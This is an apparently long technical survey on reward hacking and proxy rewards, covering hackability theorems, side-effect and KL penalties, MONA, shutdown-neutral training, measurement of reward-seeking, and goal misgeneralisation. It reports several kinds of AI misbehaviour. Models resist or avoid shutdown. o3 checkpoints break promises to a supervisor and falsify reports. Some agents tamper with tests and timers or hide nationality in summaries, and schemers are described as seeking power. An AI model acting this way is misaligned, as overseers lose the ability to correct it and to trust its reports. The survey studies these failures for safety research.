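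Training on fewer problems also helps. When He and colleagues trained models with majority voting, those given 32 or 128 problems remained stable for 600 steps, while those given 512 or more collapsed. The researchers suggest that a small set changes the model less overall. In one run, almost all of the 32 majority answers were wrong, yet scores on two other benchmarks improved, further evidence that a gain need not come from correct rewards. However, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training on the test questions sometimes made a model fail problems that its majority vote had answered correctly before training.

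He and colleagues also propose a short trial run to predict how much a model would gain from training with known answers. They record the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards are accurate, and models that take longer to reach it tend to gain more. That step comes far too late to serve as a stopping rule. Measuring accuracy also requires an answer key, because they define it by comparing the rewards with correct answers, although they say that the trial needs no known answers.

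## Adding terms that limit what the agent does

A language model trained on its own confidence can earn more and more reward while its answers get worse. Other proxies can fail in the same way if training optimizes them far enough. The designer can try to write a better proxy or add a term that limits how far the agent pursues the existing one.

### Why an incomplete reward needs a limit

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when it is safe to maximise a proxy in place of the true reward, which expresses the intended purpose exactly. They call a proxy hackable if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Training could then raise the proxy while lowering the true reward.

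In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. If the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean, a proxy that gives a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is not hackable.

That changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and never cleans the kitchen, while another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen. The first policy gets a higher expected proxy reward, 0.6 to 0.5, but the second gets a higher expected true reward, 1.5 to 0.6.

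Skalse and colleagues proved that if a set of policies contains some policy along with every slight change to its action probabilities, an unhackable proxy must either rate all policies in the set the same or rank them exactly as the true reward does. The proof is simplest for agents that can choose at random, at the start, whether to follow the best policy or the worst. Suppose some other policy is worth as much as a 70% chance of the best policy, and otherwise the worst, under one reward, but only a 40% chance under the other. A 55% chance of the best policy is then worse than that policy under one reward and better under the other, so the two rewards are hackable. To be unhackable, they must agree on the value of every policy relative to the best and the worst, and so rank all policies the same way. Considering only policies that score almost perfectly on the proxy doesn't avoid this result,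 because that set still contains some policy along with every slight change to it.

Finite sets of policies, such as all the deterministic policies in a finite environment, are an exception. For these sets, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on one line. The theorem doesn't help a designer who doesn't know the true reward find such a proxy.

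A hackable proxy doesn't always lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues call their definition of an unhackable proxy arguably too strict, because it also counts policies that training is very unlikely to find. Under this definition, a reward for washing dishes is hackable partly because an agent could neglect the dishes and solve climate change instead. They conclude that designers who keep maximising a proxy have to limit either the available policies or the amount of optimisation.

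### How much a safe reward would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a sufficiently capable agent would cause a catastrophe with almost any fixed reward for outcomes. In their model, the designer writes a proxy reward, and the agent learns exactly how its environment works and maximises that proxy. Random behaviour is fairly safe in this model, because serious harm takes skill. For example, a coding agent that acted at random would struggle to get any change accepted into a power grid's software. A skilled agent rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated tests might loosen the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and alter the simulator to hide the danger.

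They define a catastrophe as an expected true reward below a threshold $V^\dagger$. To stay above it, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

$$\frac{1}{p}\;D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(q)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. The number $q$ is close to zero if maximising an arbitrary reward almost always ends badly. The divergence compares two biased coins that land heads with probabilities $V^\dagger$ and $q$.

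If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5, $q$ is 0.001 and $p$ is one in a billion, the minimum is about four billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which designers could supply. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger, because describing one safe outcome might take terabytes and the agent might need millions or billions of alternatives. But nobody has measured $p$ or $q$, so the theorem alone doesn't show that designers can't feasibly specify a safe reward.

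The first version also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about another. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups, though human preferences are more regular than that. Both versions assume that the value of an outcome is unrelated to whether the agent can attain it, and that the designer never updates the proxy. Marklund and colleagues suggest continual feedback as a possible remedy but leave its analysis to future work.

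One theorem implies that limiting the agent can make even a poor proxy useful. If the agent is penalized for departing from a policy chosen without any information, there is some proxy and some penalty weight that give a better expected result than that policy. This holds however few bits the proxy contains, provided that some of the policies that look equally good without information could turn out better than others. The theorem doesn't identify the proxy or the weight.

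### Penalising side effects

A constrained objective needs the designer to name each cost, such as collisions. Side-effect penalties are meant to cover damage that nobody thought to list. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed relative reachability, which penalises an agent for making states harder to reach:

$$d(s_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \max\{R(b_t, x) - R(s_t, x),\; 0\}$$

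$R(s,x)$ measures how easily the agent can get from state $s$ to state $x$, from 0 (never) to 1 (immediately). The baseline $b_t$ is the comparison state, such as the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing. The designer subtracts $\lambda d$ from the reward.

Suppose a delivery robot can reach a room in 10 steps by knocking over a vase, or in 30 steps by going round it. Delivering the parcel gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.99, so the return is 0.914 for the short route and 0.747 for the long one. The state records the robot's position, whether the vase is intact and whether the parcel has arrived. The robot can go anywhere afterwards, but it can't mend the vase or take back the parcel. For simplicity, $R$ is 1 for any state the robot can still reach and 0 otherwise, and the designer subtracts the penalty once, at the end.

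After a careful delivery, half of all states are out of reach, namely those in which the parcel hasn't arrived. After a careless one, three quarters are. The totals are:

| Weight $\lambda$ | Straight through the vase | Round the vase | Stay put | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **0.84** | 0.70 | 0 | Breaks the vase |
| 1 | 0.16 | **0.25** | 0 | Delivers carefully |
| 2 | −0.59 | −0.25 | **0** | Nothing |

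Weights between about 0.67 and 1.49 produce the careful delivery. If the detour took 60 steps, no weight would produce it, because the robot would break the vase at any weight below about 1.22 and stay put at any weight above that.

The robot gives up because the penalty counts the delivery itself as a side effect. The designer can exempt deliveries, but then has to list intended effects instead of unintended ones. The state description also determines what counts as damage. A permanent scratch on the floor would be penalized as much as a broken vase if the description included it, and any harm the description left out would not be penalized.

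Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed in 2019, replaces states with a set of auxiliary goals. Leaving out a scaling factor, the agent's reward is

$$r(s,a) - \lambda \sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the return the agent could get on auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. Because of the absolute value, the agent pays for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. Picking up a master key would be expensive, which discourages the agent from seeking power but also from acquiring tools it needs. (Objectives based on human empowerment reward people's options, while this penalty holds the agent's own options steady.)

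In 2020, Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested the method in large game worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. With just one randomly generated auxiliary goal, the agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects, with a modest loss in performance. Stuart Armstrong has pointed out that the penalty measures only what the agent itself could achieve, so an agent might avoid the penalty by building a powerful helper while keeping its own abilities unchanged.

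### Choosing a baseline

Nothing in the delivery example moves except the robot, so comparing the result with the starting state or with inaction gives the same penalty. In a changing environment, the baseline can create new incentives:

- With the **starting state** as the baseline, the agent pays for changes that other people make. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test environments, a person is about to eat sushi from a conveyor belt. The agent has a reason to stop them, because eating the sushi is irreversible.
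- With **inaction since the start** as the baseline, the agent may undo its own good work. In another environment, it earns reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent can collect the reward and then put the vase back.
- With **stepwise inaction**, the comparison is with doing nothing from the current step onwards. This removes both incentives, but it also removes a useful reason to tidy up. A robot that has opened a door pays nothing extra for leaving it open, because the door would also stay open if the robot did nothing.

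Krakovna and colleagues found that relative reachability with a stepwise baseline avoided the bad incentives in their small grid worlds, while simpler baselines failed. The designer needs a model of what would happen if the agent did nothing. Doing nothing also has to be safe, which it isn't for a car on a motorway.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

If a safe policy already exists, the designer can penalise the agent for departing from it, as language-model training often does with a KL penalty. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) works out when this protects the true reward. It assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation $\rho$ across the situations that arise under the safe policy. In traffic, for example, higher average speed normally goes with shorter journeys. But when Laidlaw and colleagues trained self-driving cars to maximise average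 speed, the cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the motorway but meant that drivers on the ramps never reached their destinations.

Let $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ be the improvements over the trusted policy, in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

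The $\chi^2$ divergence measures how much the agent's occupancy measure (how often it visits each state and takes each action) differs from that of the trusted policy. If $\rho = 0.8$, $\Delta_{\text{proxy}} = 1$ and $\chi^2 = 1$, the true reward is guaranteed to improve by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 4, the bound is −0.25, so a better proxy reward no longer guarantees a better true reward.

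The $\chi^2$ divergence penalizes an agent much more than KL does for spending extra time in states the trusted policy rarely visits. If the agent spends 10% of its time in a state where the trusted policy spends 0.1%, and divides the rest of its time as the trusted policy does, KL is about 0.37 and $\chi^2$ is about 9.8.

It also matters whether the penalty applies to actions or to visited states. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. An agent could give slightly less insulin each time, which barely changed its actions, but the patient's glucose gradually moved far outside the healthy range. A penalty on visited states detects this drift. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that penalties on actions alone can almost never guarantee an improvement in the true reward.

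They trained agents on faulty proxies and then measured the true reward. Both penalties in this table use $\chi^2$, and higher numbers are better:

| Environment | Trusted policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on states and actions visited | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
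| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

For a chatbot that gives a single answer, penalties on actions and on states are equivalent. In this setting, training with a $\chi^2$ penalty gave a score of 16.94, compared with 16.81 for the usual KL penalty, 16.37 for the original model and 9.16 with no penalty. The difference between $\chi^2$ and KL is small relative to the variation between runs. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the choice between actions and states to matter more for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

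These results are the medians of five runs at the best weight for each method. The researchers found that weight using the true reward, which a designer who has only the proxy can't do. The theory suggests a weight, but it depends on $\rho$, which the designer would have to estimate by judging a sample of the trusted policy's behaviour. In the pandemic simulation, the penalty also prevented most of the possible improvement, because much better policies were far from the trusted one. The penalty can also preserve undesirable behaviour in the trusted policy.

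### Optimising one step at a time

Many reward hacks take several steps, with the agent setting something up early and collecting the reward later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove the incentive for the set-up. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step $i$, training maximises only

$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later. Later rewards have no effect on how training treats the current action, as if the discount factor were zero. Any long-term planning has to come from the overseer's approval, so the agent has no incentive to follow a plan whose merit the overseer can't see.

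This also changes what a designer can safely reward. Rewarding the courier robot for the value of carrying a parcel made it carry the parcel forever, because it could keep collecting the reward. An agent that optimises one step at a time compares only the values of the next states, so it delivers the parcel because delivery has a value of 99.03 and carrying has a value of 97.06.

In one experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model graded the tests for correctness but not coverage. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. Training with MONA used the same rewards, but the reward for the code didn't affect how the model learned to write tests. The model trained this way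 got a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

In a second experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then made decisions from the summaries. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. Unlike the MONA model, the model trained in the ordinary way encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

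The protection works only if approval doesn't depend on real outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based their approval of each summary on the decision a frozen copy of the model would make from it, the agent learned to signal nationality to the copy, and the hack returned.

The researchers also varied how far ahead the agent optimised. In a grid world, an agent received a reward of 1 for each block it pushed into a hole, and the episode ended when a camera detected a block going in. Each step reduced the reward by 0.01, so blocking the camera to push in a second block increased the total reward if it took fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents with a long horizon learned to do this, but fully myopic agents with accurate approval didn't. When the researchers added noise to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, there was a horizon at which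 agents could do the task well without learning to block the camera.

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as code that checks for each expected test and prints its answer. It also gives up good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to experts but proved brilliant. With MONA, the designer no longer has to detect every multi-step hack, but does have to divide the task into steps that an overseer can judge accurately. Farquhar and colleagues think current systems probably don't need MONA and propose it for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate.

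### Making the agent neutral about how long it runs

An agent that earns reward over time usually has a reason to keep running. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) try to train agents that have preferences between episodes of the same length but none between episodes of different lengths. Their test agents collect coins in a grid, where pressing a button delays the end of the episode.

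The agent plays the same grid many times in a row. In round $i$, a coin of value $c$ earns

$$\lambda^{\,N - (i-1)/k}\;\frac{c}{m}$$

$N$ is the number of earlier rounds that had the same length as this one, $k$ is the number of possible lengths, and $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by $m$, the most the agent could collect in a round of that length, stops longer rounds from being worth more. The first factor reduces the reward for lengths the agent has chosen more often. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.9, there are two possible lengths, and the agent has played two long rounds. In the third round, coins are worth 0.9 times their usual amount if the round is long and 1.11 times if it is short. The agent can't tell which round it is in, so it can't alternate between lengths. Thornley and colleagues proved that the best policy chooses each length equally often and collects as much as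 possible within it. Simple agents learned to do this without much more training than ordinary agents needed.

The theory predicts that a deployed agent won't resist shutdown, even though it chooses at random between trajectory lengths. In practice, resisting shutdown takes some effort and only changes the probabilities of different lengths. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proves that, under further conditions, an agent without preferences between lengths ignores those probabilities, so it has no reason to make the effort.

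*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to deep reinforcement learning and language models. In situations unlike their training, the language models could give something up to influence when they were shut down. Training lowered the average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. The share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely choice fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to zero for Llama. This is a large improvement, but a neutral agent would never make this trade, and the trained models still made it about a quarter of the time.

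In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that neutrality can make an agent much less useful. If a short episode offers one coin and a long one offers 100, a neutral agent chooses each half the time and averages 50.5, while an ordinary agent gets 100. Thornley and colleagues' measure of usefulness doesn't reflect this loss, because it divides the coins collected by $m$, the most available at the chosen length. They defined it that way because rewarding the total would teach the agent to prefer long episodes. The designer also has to know $m$ for every length, which is easy in a small grid but not in most real tasks. Neutrality doesn't limit what the agent does before it is shut down, either.

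Whether the loss is worth accepting depends partly on how often agents would resist shutdown without this training. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided a mid-task shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. None of these trials involved serious harm, so they are weak evidence about what an agent would do if its task were dangerous.

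## Testing whether a trained agent pursues reward itself

Flawed rewards seem most dangerous if the agent tries to maximise whatever reward it gets. Training may not produce such an agent. It makes a network more likely to repeat what earned reward, and the network might do so because it pursues the task, has picked up useful habits, or pursues reward itself. These agents can earn the same return in training but act differently once completing the task no longer earns the most reward.

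### Does reward become the goal?

In 2022 Alexander Turner argued that agents trained with policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO, do not in general try to get reward. Suppose a designer presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The network is processing rubbish, bins and arm movements when the reward arrives, so the update strengthens its tendency to put rubbish in bins. The robot might later discover that the button controls its updates, but it has never been rewarded for aiming for the button, so Turner saw no reason to expect it to start. If it cares about tidy floors, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of tidying.

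The usual counterargument is that training selects agents that earn a lot of reward. Turner answered that it selects just as strongly for everything that coincides with the reward, such as reaching the right-hand end of the corridor. He added that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people don't make that their overriding goal.

Critics replied that a policy-gradient method can produce an agent that tracks reward. Suppose there are two levers and only the left one gives reward. A network with no inputs learns to pull the left lever. If the designer then stops training and moves the reward to the right lever, the network keeps pulling left. A second network has a memory, receives its past rewards as inputs, and trains on many games in which the rewarded lever changes. Even after its weights are fixed, it responds to a change by pulling the old lever a few times, getting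 nothing, and switching to the other one. REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method, can train both networks, so the learning rule alone doesn't determine whether an agent tracks reward.

### Gaming, tampering and reward-seeking

Part of the disagreement comes from using "reward hacking" for different things. Take a coding agent that earns reward for each test its program passes:

- It games the specification if its program recognises the tests and prints the expected answers.
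- It tampers with the reward mechanism if it changes the software that computes or stores its reward.
- It is reward-seeking if it chooses actions because of what it believes its grader rewards.

Gaming and tampering are behaviors, while reward-seeking is a motive. A reward-seeking agent may write honest, correct code as long as it believes the grader rewards that. An agent that always skips difficult tests may do so out of habit, without any concept of a grader.

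In *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner (2025) argued that nearly all the reward hacking observed in language models is gaming, which he had not ruled out in his earlier argument. On tampering, he cites a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, towards rewriting its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. That is good evidence that tampering was rare in this experiment, but we can infer little from it about reward-seeking, because an agent can try to satisfy its grader without changing the grader's code.

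Turner acknowledges that he had no experimental data on this kind of reward-seeking, and that a model's written reasoning can't show whether it is happening. A model that writes about getting a higher reward might value reward for its own sake, but it might also just mean "doing well", be imitating texts about AI, or be pursuing reward as a step towards something else.

He also withdrew his 2022 argument that agents learn about reward too late for it to become their main goal, much as people come to care about their friends long before they hear of the brain's reward system. A language model has already been trained on text about reward and graders before its own reinforcement learning begins. It may therefore already produce thoughts about reward, and reinforcement learning can strengthen those thoughts if they lead to high scores.

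Turner gives two more reasons why models might come to optimise reward. They may imitate a stereotype from their training text, the clever AI that is always after reward. Giving models priorities has also proved easier than he expected, and reward could be one of those priorities. He still predicts that standard training alone won't produce a model that tries to influence the reward signal and reliably prefers reward over finishing the task when it can have only one.

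Readers of the essay raised several objections:

- One thought that models such as OpenAI's o3 already optimise reward in a weak sense. They find new ways to "solve the task" that nobody rewarded in training, and what they count as solving it, which can include tampering with test code, is closer to what earns reward than to what people intended.
- Another found it plausible that an AI would care about literal reward, since many people would probably stimulate their own reward systems if they could do it reliably.
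- A third described a model that had to make a function run faster and instead overwrote the timer so that it showed zero, which looks like tampering. Someone replied that the timer is an input to the reward function, like a camera, so the model was gaming the specification.

One reader also doubted that the distinction matters outside the rare cases where an agent could overwrite its own reward. The reply was that it changes a designer's priorities. If an agent pursues reward, securing the reward mechanism matters more, and the risk that the agent has learned some unrelated goal matters less.

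### Several motives that fit the same training

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, offer a way to compare these possibilities. In their model, a motivation gains influence over an AI if it leads to behaviour that causes training to strengthen that motivation. Consider a coding model whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. If reward alone determines what survives training, three kinds of motivation can do equally well:

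- A fitness-seeker wants reward itself, or something closely tied to surviving training, such as having influence once the developer deploys the model.
- A schemer wants something that its survival would make possible. If it wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run, for example, it earns reward now so that it can act on that goal later.
- A kludge is a bundle of narrower motivations, such as passing tests and writing in a style the reward model likes, that together produce the highest-scoring behaviour.

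After training, these models could behave very differently. A schemer would probably try to gain long-term power, because that helps with almost any long-term goal. A reward-seeker might carry on as if something were still grading it. A kludge's behavior would depend on its parts.

The designer's intended motivation earns less reward than all of these if the grader makes mistakes. For example, if one test in a hundred requires a wrong answer, a model that pursues only correct code fails that test, while a reward-seeker passes it.

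Because several motivations can earn the highest reward, Mallen and Shlegeris also ask which of them a network is likely to learn. Varied training favours general motivations. With 100 equally common kinds of task, a trick that works on one helps in 1% of training, while a habit of working out what the grader checks may help in all of it. But narrow habits are faster to use, and a few are enough if the developer uses only a few kinds of grader. Training also stops well short of the best possible behaviour, so a model keeps much of what it learned in pretraining. The order of training can also matter, because if early penalties teach a model never to try a certain hack, later training can't reward a subtler version of it.

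Developers can separate some of these motivations by credibly offering the model a high reward for doing something harmful or useless, which Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test. A reward-seeker accepts, even if it knows the developers will then try to train this tendency away. A model with the intended motivation declines, but so does one that mainly wants influence after deployment, so a refusal doesn't prove good intentions. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that an AI might want strong reinforcement of each action instead of a high reward for the whole episode, and that such variants carry different risks.

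### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published a way to measure reward-seeking (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model during training, the scorer of a test or a monitor in everyday use.

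Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is unreliable, because the model may not believe it or may suspect a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader's preferences and users' preferences as a test and wrote the code that users would prefer. The researchers therefore used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented memos, articles and textbooks that all treat some claim as true. They wrote about 4,600 documents for each preference. The documents describe only what someone wants from code, not how an AI responds, so the model has no behaviour to copy.

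Instilling one belief is not enough to show that a model is trying to please the grader. Suppose the documents describe a grader that favours list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, over loops. If the model then writes more comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. Højmark and colleagues call the second possibility belief transfer, and they observed it in a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. When they gave it documents about an invented EU law requiring comprehensions, the model concluded that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and wrote comprehensions.

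They solved this by setting two authorities against each other and training two copies of the same model. In the first copy's documents, the grader $G$ prefers feature $f$, while another authority $D$, such as the users, prefers its opposite, $\neg f$. The second copy's documents swap the two preferences. If $R$ is the share of programs that have feature $f$, the grader gap is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

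The rates in this example are invented. The feature is the use of double quotation marks instead of single ones, and the other authority is the users:

| Model | Double quotes when the grader prefers them | Double quotes when users prefer them | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards the grader | 70% | 40% | +30 points |
| Leans towards users | 40% | 70% | −30 points |
| Follows a fixed habit | 90% | 90% | 0 |

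A gap in percentage points can understate an effect near 0% or 100%. A drop in the rate of double quotes from 99% to 95% is only 4 points, but it cuts the odds from 99:1 to 19:1. For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues therefore replace each rate $R$ with its log-odds, $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$. On that scale, the gap between 99% and 95% is 1.65, larger than the 1.25 between 70% and 40%.

### How the gap changed during training

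Højmark and colleagues measured four checkpoints, or saved versions, of o3 from a reinforcement learning run to improve its capabilities, without safety training. They used three features of coding style and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to test every pair of authorities in both directions.

Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the first and last checkpoints, whichever of the three other authorities opposed the grader. The estimated probability of growth rounded to 1.000 for each. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority. The growth was clear on short Python problems but not on every test. On a set of ethical dilemmas that also required code, the gap between the grader and users probably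 shrank.

Something other than reward-seeking might have caused the gap to grow. For example, later checkpoints mentioned the invented documents more often in their reasoning. When the researchers kept only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, the average gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997. But this left few answers from the first checkpoint, at most 1.1% on each of ten tests. A model with more training might also find it more believable that graders care about quotation marks than that executives do. When asked how realistic the documents were, the late checkpoint gave slightly lower scores for all authorities, but the researchers consider this only weak evidence against that explanation.

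### Honesty that depends on the grader

Højmark and colleagues then replaced coding style with a choice between honesty and finishing a task. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. In the test itself, the model needs a file-editing tool to finish a coding task, but can get access only by promising a supervisor never to use it. The table gives the share of runs in which the model made the promise and broke it:

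| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to. The 9% rate is more informative, because the model could keep its word and usually did when it believed that the grader wanted honesty and the leadership didn't. In one transcript the researchers chose as an illustration, the model recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, and broke the promise.

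In a second test, the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one. All these results come from one training run, and the rates may not apply to the released o3 because these checkpoints had no safety training.

### Checking the measure

To test whether the gap reflects what a model pursues, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. One learned to please the grader, one the user and one the leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority each time. On three other tests, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

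Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two more models, which had learned to edit test files during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. On short Python problems, the average gap for comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version trained to hack, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. This fits Redwood's impression that the first model had become more reward-seeking than the second. A narrow habit of editing test files wouldn't explain the larger gaps, because the documents never mentioned such hacks. But no one has independently established how reward-seeking the two models are, so they are a less direct check than the models trained to please a known authority.

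### What a grader gap cannot distinguish

A large gap doesn't show why a model follows its grader. The model might value approval for its own sake (terminal reward-seeking) or want approval so that nobody changes some other goal it has (instrumental reward-seeking). Either kind of model would break the promise when it believed the grader rewarded doing so. They would differ once the grader could no longer affect them, because the instrumental reward-seeker would no longer have a reason to seek its approval.

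The gap may not distinguish reward-seeking from a strong drive to succeed. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* suggests that today's models pursue something like apparent success at the task, mostly through a collection of habits that worked in training. Such a model could follow the grader's preferences, as a reward-seeking model would, if it treated the grader's verdict as the definition of success.

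The results also do not refute Turner's prediction, which concerns whether a model interferes with the reward signal, but they weaken the broader idea that reinforcement learning leaves a model indifferent to what its grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents graders internally without mentioning them, and that suppressing this representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

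A small gap could mean that the model isn't reward-seeking or that it didn't recall the documents during the task. The comparison also covers only the authorities that the researchers chose, so a model could care more about something they left out, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models. In an online discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, one reader asked whether the method works only because models haven't yet learned to distrust their training documents. The researchers are unsure whether it will work on more capable models.

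### Treating a reward function as a statement of the goal

Even a reward that expresses the designer's purpose exactly doesn't determine why a trained agent behaves well.

Turner argues that a reward function is better understood as a schedule for strengthening behaviour than as a description of what is good. Potential-based shaping partly supports this view, because it rewards steps that have no value in themselves. But the designer still has to get the reward right, because it determines which behaviour training strengthens. If the agent becomes reward-seeking, errors in the reward matter even more, because the agent may look for them.

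However, correcting the reward may not change the model's motive. If a model keeps promises only when it believes the grader checks for honesty, penalizing it for lying may teach it only that this grader checks. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of their study, Højmark and colleagues recommend testing checkpoints during training instead of waiting until the model is in use. They suggest a sudden rise in the gap between grader and developer could be a warning sign that the grader has begun to reward something the developer didn't intend.

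Mallen and Shlegeris describe another precaution, changing the training instructions to match what the grader actually rewards. A model that simply follows instructions then loses less reward, so a model that tries to work out what the grader rewards has less of an advantage.

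## Testing which feature of the world an agent has learned to pursue

Many things besides a grader's approval can coincide with good work during training. The corridor robot, for example, earned the same return whether it had learned to go to the door or to go right. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) give two preconditions for an agent to learn a wrong goal from a correct reward. Training has to be varied enough for the agent's skills to work in new environments, and some proxy has to match the reward in training but not later. They expect agents to learn proxies that are easier for the network to detect than the intended goal, or that the agent achieves more often.

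### A test that separates the features

A designer can find out which feature an agent pursues in four steps:

1. List the features that coincide with the purpose in training. For the robot, these include the door, the right-hand end and, if every door in training was blue, the colour blue.
2. Build situations that separate them, such as a corridor with a red door on the left and a blue cupboard on the right.
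3. Check that the agent is still competent. Shah and colleagues speak of goal misgeneralisation only if the agent could still achieve the intended goal in the new situation, perhaps after a little extra tuning. When they turned the view of their sphere-visiting agent upside down, it simply got stuck, which is a failure of ability.
4. Record what the agent chooses over many trials, and compare this with how often it would reach each object by accident.

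Skipping the last comparison can be misleading. In CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with random coin positions, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent ran past coins that were not directly in its way, and it may have done better than the baseline only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

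### Coins, cheese and keys

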